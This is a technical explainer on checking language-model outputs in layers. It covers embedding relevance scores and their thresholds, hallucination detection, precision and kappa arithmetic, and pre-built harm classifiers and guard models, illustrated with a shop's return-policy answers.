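# Evaluating language model outputs in layers: embedding relevance checks, harm detectors, model judges and expert review

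## The four kinds of check and the errors they make

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Many companies now use one in a customer-service chat, a search box or a clinical note-taker, and they need to know how often its answers are bad. Reading every answer is impractical for a busy product, so teams combine four kinds of check, called layers: an automatic score for whether the answer addresses the question, a ready-made detector for harmful content, a second language model that grades the first, and human experts who read a sample. The model being checked is called the graded model, and it is often a small one that the team chose for cost or speed.

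### Why an answer key is not enough

The simplest test, exact matching, compares the output with a reference answer character by character. It works when only one string can be right. Evidently AI's *LLM evaluation metrics and methods, explained simply*, a software vendor's guide, gives the example of a system that extracts job titles from job advertisements.

Most questions put to an assistant can be answered correctly in many different wordings. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. If the set has one member, comparing strings is enough. But in ordinary language the set contains every acceptable paraphrase, and there is no efficient way to list them all.

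Exact matching fails correct answers that are worded differently from the key. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) put 142 questions about Australian clinical rules to 28 models and accepted only exact matches. Some models lost the mark for writing "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb". On nine of the affected questions, models failed 107 times even when given the rule. Cleaning up capitals, underscores and articles by program turned 25 of those failures into passes, and most of the remaining answers paraphrased the key. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians graded free-text answers, including 2,963 from Gemini 2.5 Flash on items where no tested model had reproduced the reference wording. Exact matching would have marked all 2,963 wrong, but the physicians judged 59.2% of them correct.

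Free-text answers can also be partly wrong. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, sort answers into eight classes. An answer can repeat the reference, paraphrase it, or give a different answer that is just as correct. It can add accurate information, leave something out, or add something false to a correct answer. It can also contradict the reference, and the last class covers all other mistakes. The researchers then took pairs of answers from different classes and measured how often common automatic scores ranked the more correct one higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, was right 51.6% of the time, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words, 56.2%. A metric the researchers built for this purpose, which tests whether each answer logically implies the other, reached 77.7%.

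### One question, five answers

An invented example will serve throughout. A shop's assistant runs on a small model. A customer asks how long she has to return a pair of shoes, and the limit on the shop's policy page is 30 days. Consider five possible answers:

- (A) "30 days".
- (B) "60 days".
- (C) A paragraph about shoe styles.
- (D) "30 days", followed by an insult.
- (E) "30 days", though staff know that the policy page is out of date.

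Only (A) is good. (A) and (E) are the same words, and the difference between them lies entirely in whether the page is current.

A **relevance check** scores how relevant an answer is to a question. It usually turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and measures how close the two embeddings are. Embeddings are made so that texts used in similar ways lie close together. Ragas, an open-source evaluation library, offers a version that scores from 0 to 1 and, according to its documentation, works "without evaluating factual accuracy". The check should give (C) a low score, but (B) passes because "60 days" is as relevant to the customer's question as "30 days".

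A **harm detector** takes the answer, sometimes with the question, and returns a label for each category on a fixed list, such as violence or harassment, usually with a score. Suppliers define the categories differently, which matters for (D). OpenAI's moderation model returns an overall flag and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each category. Its harassment category covers abusive language towards any target, including insults to a customer. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists a separate category for insults. Microsoft's detector for hateful and unfair content grades severity from 0 to 7 and by default passes anything up to 3. Negative remarks about an individual that don't refer to a social group rate 2 to 3, so (D) could get through.

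A **judge** is a general language model prompted to grade answers. It receives the question, the answer and a rubric of written criteria, and returns a score or verdict, often with a reason. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes the judges used to evaluate Dash, a work assistant from Dropbox. Those judges also receive the source documents where there are any, and occasionally a hidden reference answer. In one sample output, an answer scores 4 for factual accuracy but 1 for citations because it cited a source that was not among the documents. A judge can catch (B) if the team includes the policy page in the prompt, because the answer's 60 days conflicts with the page's 30. Without the page, nothing in the prompt contradicts 60 days, which is an ordinary return period.

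**Expert review.** A person who knows the subject reads the question and the answer, grades the answer against the rubric and often writes a corrected one. Langfuse's *How to build an LLM evaluation strategy*, another vendor's guide, says human review takes hours to days, compared with seconds for a model judge, and warns that verdicts vary between reviewers. Because review is slow, experts see only some of the answers. At Dropbox, engineers read 5–10% of the standing set of test questions at each release. Unlike the other layers, a member of the shop's staff can draw on knowledge that nobody has written down.

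| Answer | Relevance check | Harm detector | Judge | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) correct | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| (B) wrong period | passes | passes | flags, if the prompt includes the policy page | flags |
| (C) off the subject | flags | passes | flags | flags |
| (D) correct, with an insult | probably passes | depends on categories and threshold | flags, if the rubric covers tone | flags |
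| (E) out of date | passes | passes | passes | flags, if the expert knows of the change |

Layers that work properly should give these verdicts, but all of them make mistakes on cases they are supposed to handle. (E) is a different problem, because giving the judge the policy page makes it more confident in the wrong answer. A very similar problem occurred in AusClinBench, on a question about how long preventive treatment should last after acute rheumatic fever. Epstein had taken the answer key from a 2017 review that the Australian guideline had since superseded. As a result, 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current rule, and eight were marked right for giving the old one. Epstein later corrected the key and rescored the answers.

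### Checks with and without a reference answer

A reference answer is an answer that someone has written or approved in advance for a particular question. Exact matching and word-overlap scores such as BLEU need one, but harm detectors and relevance checks that compare the answer with the question do not. A model judge can work with or without a reference answer, and the choice makes a large difference.

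Chandak and colleagues measured that difference on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. They had DeepSeek-V3 grade a smaller model's answers, once with the correct answer (the reference) in the prompt and once without. Its agreement with the program's verdicts was 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without, measured by Scott's pi, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters, several hundred times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, reached 0.97 with the reference. Deciding whether two answers match is usually easier than working out whether one answer is true. But if the task is to produce any graph that contains a cycle, for example, checking for the cycle is easier than comparing the graph with a reference graph.

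Nobody has written a reference answer to a live customer question, so reference-based checks mostly run on test sets that a team has prepared. The policy page is a partial substitute because, although it doesn't answer the customer's specific question, a judge can check an answer against it. The same page works for every question about returns until the policy changes.

### Informing the team or blocking the answer

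Offline evaluation runs the assistant on a prepared set of questions, with no customer waiting for the answers, and grades the results. The team uses the grades to decide what to change or whether to release. Kulkarni and colleagues describe how Dropbox runs about 150 test questions on every proposed code change and gets the grades in under ten minutes. Poor grades can block the change.

A live filter, or guardrail, sits between the graded model and the user. It checks each answer before the user sees it and can withhold it, redact part of it or have the model try again. With the AWS product, the shop can write the message that the customer gets in place of a withheld answer.

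An offline judge that wrongly flags a good answer wastes some of an engineer's time, but a live filter that does so denies a customer a correct answer. Teams treat such cases as bugs in the product, according to hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, a practitioner's page. The same page says live filters typically have a few milliseconds to run, which favours keyword lists and small classifiers over judges. Many assistants display an answer word by word as the model generates it, but the moderation scores that OpenAI supplies with a streamed answer arrive only once the full text exists. To filter on those scores, the shop would have to hold back the whole answer until they arrive.

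Teams also grade samples of live traffic after the answers have gone out. Langfuse suggests that 5–10% of traffic is usually enough to see trends. The samples contain real customers' questions, which a prepared set never quite matches, but the grades come too late to protect the customer who asked.

The layers aren't tied to particular jobs. Databricks lets customers run the same check either to enforce its verdict or only to record it, so a team can see how a filter performs on real traffic before letting it block anything. Judges can also run live. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), Netflix reports using one judge both to hold back weak explanations of its recommendations and to guide their rewriting.

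### Counting the errors

A layer flags an answer when it classifies the answer as bad. A miss is a bad answer that the layer passes, and a false alarm is a good answer that it flags. These terms are clearer than "positive" and "negative", because some papers use "positive" for a good answer and others use it for a bad one.

The base rate is the share of all answers that are bad. A layer's miss rate is the share of bad answers that it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad. Many sources report recall, which is 1 minus the miss rate when "positive" means bad.

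Suppose the shop's assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are bad, a base rate of 2%. A judge with a miss rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 5% grades them all:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Good answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

Of the 640 flagged answers, 150 are bad, so precision is 23%. More than three flags in four are false alarms, from a judge that is right about 95% of good answers. The cause is the base rate: there are 49 good answers for every bad one, and 5% of a very large group outnumbers 75% of a small one. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate,

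precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

The same judge's precision would rise to 79% on a much worse assistant, one that gave bad answers 20% of the time. Precision measured on a test set with many bad answers therefore overstates the judge's precision on live traffic, where bad answers are rarer. To reach 50% precision on the shop's traffic at the same miss rate, the judge's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.5%.

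The share of answers flagged is also a poor estimate of the share that are bad. This judge flags 6.4% of the traffic, which is three times the actual failure rate.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many evaluations report only the percentage of answers on which the model judge and the experts agree. When most answers are good, this percentage can be high even if the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. If experts rate 92 out of 100 answers as good, a judge that passes every answer without reading it will agree with them 92% of the time.

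Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The pass-everything judge says "good" 100% of the time and the experts say it 92% of the time, so chance agreement on "good" is 1 × 0.92. Chance agreement on "bad" is 0 × 0.08. That makes *p*ₑ 0.92, exactly the observed agreement, and kappa is 0.

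Another judge, given the same 100 answers, catches six of the eight bad ones and wrongly flags five good ones. It agrees with the experts on 93 answers, one more than the judge that read nothing. Its chance agreement is 0.89 × 0.92 + 0.11 × 0.08, or about 0.83, and its kappa is 0.59. For comparison, Yotkova and colleagues had people re-label 1,638 answers that a language-model pipeline had sorted into their eight classes, and reported a kappa of 0.78 between the two sets of labels.

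The judge in the 10,000-answer example agrees with the correct label on 94.6% of answers, and its kappa is 0.34. Passing every answer unread would raise agreement to 98% but let all 200 bad answers through.

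## Measuring relevance with embeddings

Whether closeness between two embeddings means a good answer depends on how the embedding model learned to place texts.

### How contrastive training places texts

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) compared 24 embedding models, whose embeddings contain 384 to 4,096 numbers. Developers usually train these models with contrastive learning, using pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer. They adjust the model so that the embeddings of paired texts move closer together and those of unpaired texts move apart.

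Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, gives a standard formula for the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a text *A* with the partner *P*,

loss = −log [ exp(*s*(*A*, *P*)/τ) / Σ exp(*s*(*A*, *D*)/τ) ].

Here *s* is the similarity of two embeddings. The sum runs over *P* and every other candidate text *D* in the same training batch, and τ is a small constant, 0.05 in Adeola's experiment. As *A* becomes much more similar to its partner *P* than to the other candidates, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0.

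In a batch with only one text besides *A* and its partner, *A* might have a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.7 to the other text. Dividing by 0.05 gives 16 and 14, so the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the similarities were swapped, the loss would be 2.13, and training would change the model much more.

The formula doesn't depend on whether a text is true. A batch usually mixes many subjects, so a model can match a question about returning shoes to its answer by subject alone. Encoding whether the answer gave a return period of 30 days or 60 helps little with the matching. Marín (2026) concludes more generally in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that texts with the same vocabulary, topic and sentence structure end up close together whether or not they are correct.

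### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

where |*u*| is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when both embeddings point in the same direction.

To show the arithmetic, suppose each embedding has only three numbers. The customer's question about the return period is at (2, 2, 1), and the correct answer, "30 days", is at (2, 1, 2). Multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Both embeddings have length 3, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. The paragraph about shoe styles is at (−1, 2, 2), which also has length 3. Its sum with the question is −2 + 4 + 2 = 4, so the cosine is 4/9, or 0.44.

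The wrong answer, "60 days", is at (5, 3, 5). The sum is 21 and the length is about 7.68, so the cosine is 21/(3 × 7.68), or 0.91. This embedding is more than twice as long as the others, but dividing by length removes that difference, so only direction affects the cosine. A check that flags anything under 0.7 would catch the paragraph about styles but pass both return periods, and the wrong one scores slightly higher. These positions are invented, but measurements on real models show the same pattern.

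### Three versions of the check

The simplest check embeds the question and the answer and calculates the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Its weakness is that a good answer doesn't have to resemble its question. "30 days" can be a good answer to "How long do I have to return these shoes?" even though they share no words, while a reply that only repeated the question would score close to 1.

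A second version compares the answer with a text it should resemble, either a reference answer or a source document, instead of with the question. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, used this method to label a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions. Their program first looked for an approved answer word for word inside the response. If it found none, it computed the cosine similarity between the response and each approved answer, and passed the response if the highest score was at least 0.72. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, used a similar procedure with source documents, comparing each answer with every document that the system had retrieved and keeping the closest match.

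The third version is the answer-relevance score from the Ragas library, which Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, designed for systems that look up documents before answering. It works backwards from the answer:

1. A language model reads the answer, without the question, and writes several questions that the answer would fit.
2. An embedding model embeds those questions and the customer's real question.
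3. The program takes the cosine between the real question *q* and each written question *q*ᵢ and averages them:

answer relevance = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*q*, *q*ᵢ).

Suppose the shop's assistant writes, "You can return the shoes within 30 days." The model might produce three versions of "How long do I have to return the shoes?", with cosines of 0.95, 0.91 and 0.84 to the real question, and the score would be their average, 0.90. Comparing questions with questions avoids the mismatch in form between a question and an answer, but it also leaves out the fact that matters most, the length of the return period. If the assistant had written "60 days", the model would very probably have produced the same three questions, because the number appears only in the answer.

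Es and colleagues wanted the score to fall when an answer is incomplete or padded. A padded answer leads the model to generate questions about the padding, which are less similar to the actual question. But a bare "30 days" could also score low, since a model that sees only the answer might write "How long is the month of June?" The method also calls a language model for every answer, which makes it slower and more expensive than comparing two embeddings.

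### Choosing a threshold

All three versions produce a number, so a team that wants a verdict has to pick a threshold below which the check flags an answer. The sound way to pick it is to score answers that people have already labelled and count the misses and false alarms at each threshold. Raising the threshold catches more bad answers but also flags more good ones. Salehmohamed and colleagues chose 0.72 by balancing misses against false alarms on examples they had set aside for this.

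Software often comes with a default threshold. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, read the code of nine checks that compare cosine similarity with a fixed threshold and found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. LlamaIndex, a widely used library for building language model applications, includes an answer grader that accepts any score of 0.8 or higher by default. On Frias's test sentences, that threshold accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. These rates are rough because the test set had only 80 sentence pairs, all from one project and labelled by one annotator.

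No constant can suit every embedding model, because each model packs its scores into a different range. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8. The models differed enormously in how many pairs reached a cosine of 0.8:

| Embedding model | Share of pairs with a cosine of 0.8 or more | Of those, share that people also rated 0.8 or more |
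|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% |

All six models ranked the pairs in roughly the same order as the human raters, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. Their scores differ mainly in scale, partly because of training. One model, E5, was trained with the constant τ set to 0.01, and 83% of its cosines were 0.8 or above. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) reports the same pattern for two models on 18,785 pairs of idioms. The two models ordered the pairs similarly, but the same threshold kept very different numbers of them.

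Tacheny's remedy is to leave the embeddings alone and translate the score. For each model he fitted a rising curve from cosine to human rating, for example

*g*(*s*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*as* + *b*))),

where *s* is the cosine and *a* and *b* are fitted to the rated pairs. Because the curve only rises, it never changes which of two pairs scores higher. After translation, between 79% and 86% of the pairs that reached 0.8 also had a human rating of at least 0.8, whichever model produced the score. But on two other datasets, whose raters had worked under different instructions, the translated scores no longer matched the human ratings.

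A threshold can fail on new data even when the embedding model stays the same. Frias sorted sentence pairs by how many words they shared. The best threshold for closely worded pairs differed from the best one for differently worded pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. The shop can't know in advance which kind of pair a live check will get. If it set its threshold on one-line answers, it would have to retest the threshold before relying on it for long ones and after any change of embedding model.

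### Ragas scores against human ratings

Es and colleagues tested answer relevance on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one ordinary answer and one deliberately incomplete answer. Two people then picked the more relevant answer, agreeing in about 90% of cases. The Ragas score was higher for the answer they picked 78% of the time. ChatGPT scored that answer higher 52% of the time when asked to rate relevance out of ten, and chose it 40% of the time when asked to pick between the two directly. Both ChatGPT baselines used a 2023 model, so they are a poor guide to what model judges can do now.

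Choosing between two answers requires no threshold, but a team checking live traffic needs one to decide whether to pass or flag each answer. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *ragR*. They built a version of Ragas for the R programming language and ran it on 90 answers, 30 each about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Two people independently graded every answer as fully, partly or not relevant. The researchers converted the automatic scores to the same three grades, counting scores above 0.75 as fully relevant and scores below 0.25 as not relevant. The converted scores matched the human grades on 90%, 80% and 82% of the answers.

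Those figures are weak evidence that the automatic score can detect bad answers, because there were few to detect. Both raters graded all 60 answers about the textbook and the policy brief as fully relevant, so a check that passed every answer unread would have matched them perfectly. The automatic grade was lower for nine of the 60, a false alarm rate of 15%, and one of the nine received the bottom grade. The raters found a few less relevant answers about *Alice*, but the automatic method gave low scores to different ones. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was −0.07, slightly worse than chance.

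Rehman and colleagues put more weight on another statistic, Gwet's AC2, which stays high when nearly all answers deserve the same grade. They describe the agreement as strong, with AC2 values from 0.85 to 0.95. They also deliberately chose only questions that the documents could answer. Because there were so few irrelevant answers to find, the experiment gives some idea of the false alarm rate but almost none of the miss rate.

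### Why a wrong answer can be a close match

The Ragas score isn't meant to measure accuracy, but teams are still tempted to treat high similarity as a sign that an answer is right, especially when they compare the answer with a reference answer or a source. An answer that says "60 days" can be wrong even though it closely resembles a correct answer of "30 days", because the two phrases share a topic, unit and grammatical form and differ by only one character.

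Deng, Duan and colleagues tested this kind of difference directly in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025). They wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that were identical except for the number, such as a stake of 20% or 5%. Thirteen embedding models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. For two-digit whole numbers, like those in the shop's answers, the average was 52.5%. A few models did much better on some formats, up to 74% on decimals such as 0.8.

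Opitz and Michail found that the similarity between embeddings of measurements reflects their spelling more than their size. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Across all 24 models, the embeddings correctly showed which of two quantities was closer to a third 68% of the time, and the best model scored 75%.

Longer texts make the problem worse, because one wrong word is a smaller part of the whole. For each of 8,327 passages, Adeola had a language model produce a rewrite that kept all the facts and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. With an ordinary embedding model, the false near-copies had an average similarity of 0.99 to the originals, compared with 0.83 for the faithful rewrites. The near-copy scored higher in 99.6% of cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the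 originals, which accounts for part of the gap, but the near-copies still scored 0.12 higher on average in the quarter of cases where the rewrite added the least length.

Retraining the model on examples of this kind helped only partly. It still scored the false near-copy higher 71% of the time, and it became worse at scoring summaries because it gave low scores to texts that merely left something out.

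Negation can also leave the cosine high. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting "not" into a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" left the cosine at 0.98. Frias also examined a check in a working product that was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed its meaning. It was set to raise an alarm below a cosine of 0.60. In one test, "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", and the cosine was 0.96. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test, none of which scored below 0.83.

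Comparing an answer with a good reference doesn't solve this either. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 language models what they knew about thousands of people, tools and events, and had a judge decide whether each answer contained a specific true fact. They also measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each answer and a reference description. Across about 128,000 answers, the similarity averaged 0.88 for those that contained such a fact and 0.80 for those that didn't. The two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist still describes a career in computer science, so its embedding is close to that of the true biography.

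### Similarity as a detector of hallucinations

In a system that answers from documents, a hallucination is a claim that the documents don't support. Sinha measured how well similarity detects hallucinations, with the miss rate fixed in advance. Each answer's score gave equal weight to three parts: the distance between the answer and the closest document, a separate classifier's estimate of whether the documents implied each sentence, and a comparison of individual words. A higher score meant that the answer was more likely to be a hallucination.

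To set the threshold, Sinha scored a set of *n* known hallucinations, sorted the scores from lowest to highest, and took the one at position (*n* + 1) × 0.05, rounded up. With 600 examples, that is the 31st-lowest score. Thirty hallucinations score below it, so flagging everything at or above it catches 95% of them. This calculation doesn't show how many good answers the same threshold would flag.

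| Dataset | Where the bad answers came from | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | correct answers to other questions, swapped in | 96% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, asked to write false answers | 95% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | ordinary output of six language models | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | biographies by GPT-3, an early model | 97% | 50% |

The swapped answers were easy to detect because they came from different questions, and their scores didn't overlap with those of the good answers. On HaluEval, the threshold had to drop from 0.474 to 0.060 to catch 95% of the bad answers, and every good answer scored above 0.060, so all of them were flagged too. Using embeddings alone also flagged 100% of the good answers, as did using a larger embedding model from OpenAI. The WikiBio figure is uncertain because 92% of those texts contained errors, which left few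 good ones to count.

RAGTruth is the most relevant of these datasets for a working product because the models made their mistakes without being asked to. The shop has 10,000 answers, of which 200 are bad. At the RAGTruth rates, the check would flag nearly 8,800 answers, and about 190 of those would actually be bad. That is a precision of 2.2%, compared with 2% for picking answers at random.

Sinha also gave 200 HaluEval examples to a judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a short prompt asking whether the answer was faithful to the document. The judge wrongly flagged 7% of good answers but caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimated that the similarity score, with a threshold set to catch the same 67%, would wrongly flag about 78% of good answers. Flagging 67% of all answers at random would do better, with 67% false alarms.

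### A more favourable result on the same dataset

Marín tested a different score on 10,000 HaluEval questions. For a response *r*, a question *q* and a source *c*, it is the ratio of two angles:

ratio = angle(*r*, *q*) / angle(*r*, *c*).

If the response draws on the source, it should lie nearer to the source than to the question, and the ratio should exceed 1. If it elaborates on the question without using the source, the ratio should fall below 1. The ratio averaged 1.18 for good answers and 0.91 for hallucinations, and its mean AUROC across five embedding models was 0.805.

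AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank good answers as more suspicious than bad ones.

A relevance check can have a good AUROC and still have a very high false-alarm rate at a particular threshold. Suppose a check scores five bad answers and five good ones. It rates four of the bad answers as more suspicious than every good answer, and the fifth as less suspicious than any good answer. Of the 25 possible pairs of one bad and one good answer, 20 are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.80. A threshold that catches four of the bad answers can avoid false alarms entirely, but catching all five requires flagging every good answer. Sinha required catching 95%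 of bad answers, while Marín averaged over all possible thresholds.

That explains only part of the difference. AUROC also equals the average share of bad answers caught across all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Sinha's score caught at most 67% at any false alarm rate up to 78%, and Sinha's other figures imply an AUROC of at most about 0.71 on HaluEval. So the two scores must rank the answers differently. Marín's score depends on the question, which Sinha's leaves out. The plain cosine between question and answer did even better than Marín's score in Marín's test, with an AUROC of 0.941.

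Such a good result from so simple a measure suggests that HaluEval is an unusual dataset. Marín's explanation is that text written under an instruction to be false shows signs of that instruction. To test this, he had one non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, and paired each wrong answer with a correct one of similar length. The correct answer was closer to the question in 69–78% of these pairs, depending on the embedding model, compared with 88–97% on HaluEval.

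The instruction can't be the whole cause of the drop. Marín also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write deliberately false answers to the same 212 questions, and the correct answer was closer in 73–76% of those pairs, about the same as for the human errors. Something else about HaluEval's answers makes them easy to tell apart. Neither 0.805 nor 0.941 is a reliable forecast for a real product. Even the 69–78% comes from a test that had the correct answer for comparison, which a live check doesn't have.

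### Three kinds of error

Marín divides errors into three types by where the wrong answer lies in the embedding space. An unfaithful answer ignores the source and stays close to the question, which the ratio of angles is meant to catch. A confabulation brings in foreign material, such as an invented institution or a mechanism from another field. To detect confabulations, Marín averages the directions from question to answer across a set of verified pairs. A new answer is suspicious if it lies in a different direction from its question. An error within the frame uses the vocabulary of a correct answer but gets a fact wrong.

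| Kind of error | Example | Detection by geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful to the source | elaborates on the question and ignores the document | ratio of angles: AUROC 0.805 on HaluEval |
| Confabulation | explains gene editing as the correction of protein folding | direction of the step: about 0.70 on claims labelled by experts |
| Error within the frame | "Sydney" for the capital of Australia | direction of the step: 0.535, close to chance; plain cosine: 0.365 |

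The figures in the last row come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that each have a true answer and a popular misconception. An AUROC of 0.365 means that the misconception was usually closer to the question than the truth was. Marín attributes this to style, since the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged. The 212 human-written errors showed a similar divide. The correct answer was closer in only 57% of pairs in subjects where answers follow a template, such as descriptions of database commands, compared with 88% for explanations of how something works. Writing "60 days" instead of "30 days" is a nearly pure example of an error within the frame, because only the number changes.

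Marín argues, as a working hypothesis without a proof, that no measure of angles between questions and answers can separate such errors from correct answers. Frias has evidence that this hypothesis may be too strong. He compared sentences that reversed an instruction with sentences that paraphrased it, and matched the two groups so that they shared equally many words with the original. The best two of his nine embedding set-ups distinguished reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90, so they evidently capture some information about meaning. In ordinary text, though, a reversal typically changes one word and a paraphrase changes most of them, and the effect of wording is much larger than the effect of meaning. When Frias put one of the two best models into the product's check, the check did no better than chance.

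### What a relevance check can catch

The evidence for embedding checks is strongest when an answer belongs to another question. In Sinha's experiment, the swapped answers came from the same broad subject as the question, and the combined score still caught 96% of them with no false alarms. The paragraph about shoe styles is an answer of this kind. A fault that sends the assistant the wrong customer's question or the wrong document would produce many more.

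The Ragas method can also reasonably be used to catch empty and evasive answers. It prompts a language model to identify noncommittal replies, and Rehman and colleagues note that "I don't know based on the provided context" automatically scores zero. Comparing the answer directly with the question is less dependable, because a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with returning your shoes" is still about returning shoes. A team also has to decide how to treat justified refusals. If the policy page doesn't cover the customer's case, "I don't know" is the right answer and a score of zero is a false alarm.

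Averages over many answers can reveal drift, a gradual change in what the assistant talks about or how it writes. If the shop's mean score has been steady for months and falls in the week after a software update, someone should read a sample of that week's answers. The shop can notice such a fall without setting a threshold for individual answers, but it needs to use the same embedding model throughout, because changing the model would itself shift the average. A steady average is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because it would hardly move if the assistant began telling every customer 60 days.

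For single answers, the score works best with a low threshold that flags only the plainly irrelevant ones, which keeps false alarms down. Comparing two embeddings takes little compute, so the check can run on every answer before a slower layer, such as a model judge, evaluates the rest.

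## Pre-built harm detectors

Harm detectors look for answers like (D), which gives the right return period and then insults the customer. A team can start using one without labelling any examples, because the supplier has already decided what counts as harm.

### Harm as a list of categories

Each category on a supplier's list has a written definition. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists 13 categories for OpenAI's detector. They cover hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit activity, and most of these topics include narrower categories, such as hate combined with threats. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes Alibaba's detector, which has 28 categories, from drug crimes to unlicensed financial advice.

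A harm detector will probably pass content that fits none of its categories, however much damage that content does. The answer "60 days" is wrong, but it isn't hateful, violent or sexual. Neither is a polite answer telling a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix when they give off a poisonous gas. Alibaba's list goes further than most, with a category that includes "unsafe and unverified medical advice". But to apply that definition to a particular dose, the detector needs information about the correct dose.

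Lists also handle harm poorly when it depends on who is asking. Instructions for opening a lock without its key are useful to both a locksmith's apprentice and a burglar. Microsoft's evaluators for violence, self-harm, hate and sexual content take the question and the answer as inputs, but no information about the user. A detector with these inputs cannot distinguish between the apprentice and the burglar if they type the same question and get the same answer.

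### Three designs

The oldest of the three designs is a trained classifier. The supplier writes a policy, collects and labels thousands of examples under it, and trains the classifier until its scores match the labels. At run time the classifier gives a score for each category, and a program compares the scores with thresholds. Answer (D) might score 0.81 for harassment and 0.01 for violence.

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that a pre-built harm classifier is never given the policy. It has to infer the rules from what the harmful examples in its training data have in common. The classifier is fast and cheap to run, but the supplier must retrain it whenever the policy changes.

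A guard model is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned to label conversations. Meta built Llama Guard 3 from its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and the ShieldGemma family uses Google's Gemma 2, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). WildGuard and Qwen3Guard work similarly. A program places the conversation in a template and prompts the model to judge the user's message or the assistant's answer. Llama Guard 3 then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the text violates.

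Since the verdict is a generated word, its probability can serve as a confidence score:

*P*(unsafe) = *p*("unsafe") / [*p*("unsafe") + *p*("safe")].

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Alibaba's guard generates the category first and can then add an explanation. A team can set a separate threshold for each category, so the shop could be stricter about abuse than about financial advice.

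The third design takes the policy as an input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, receives a policy and a piece of content, then generates a chain of reasoning followed by a conclusion. The team can change the rules by editing the policy text.

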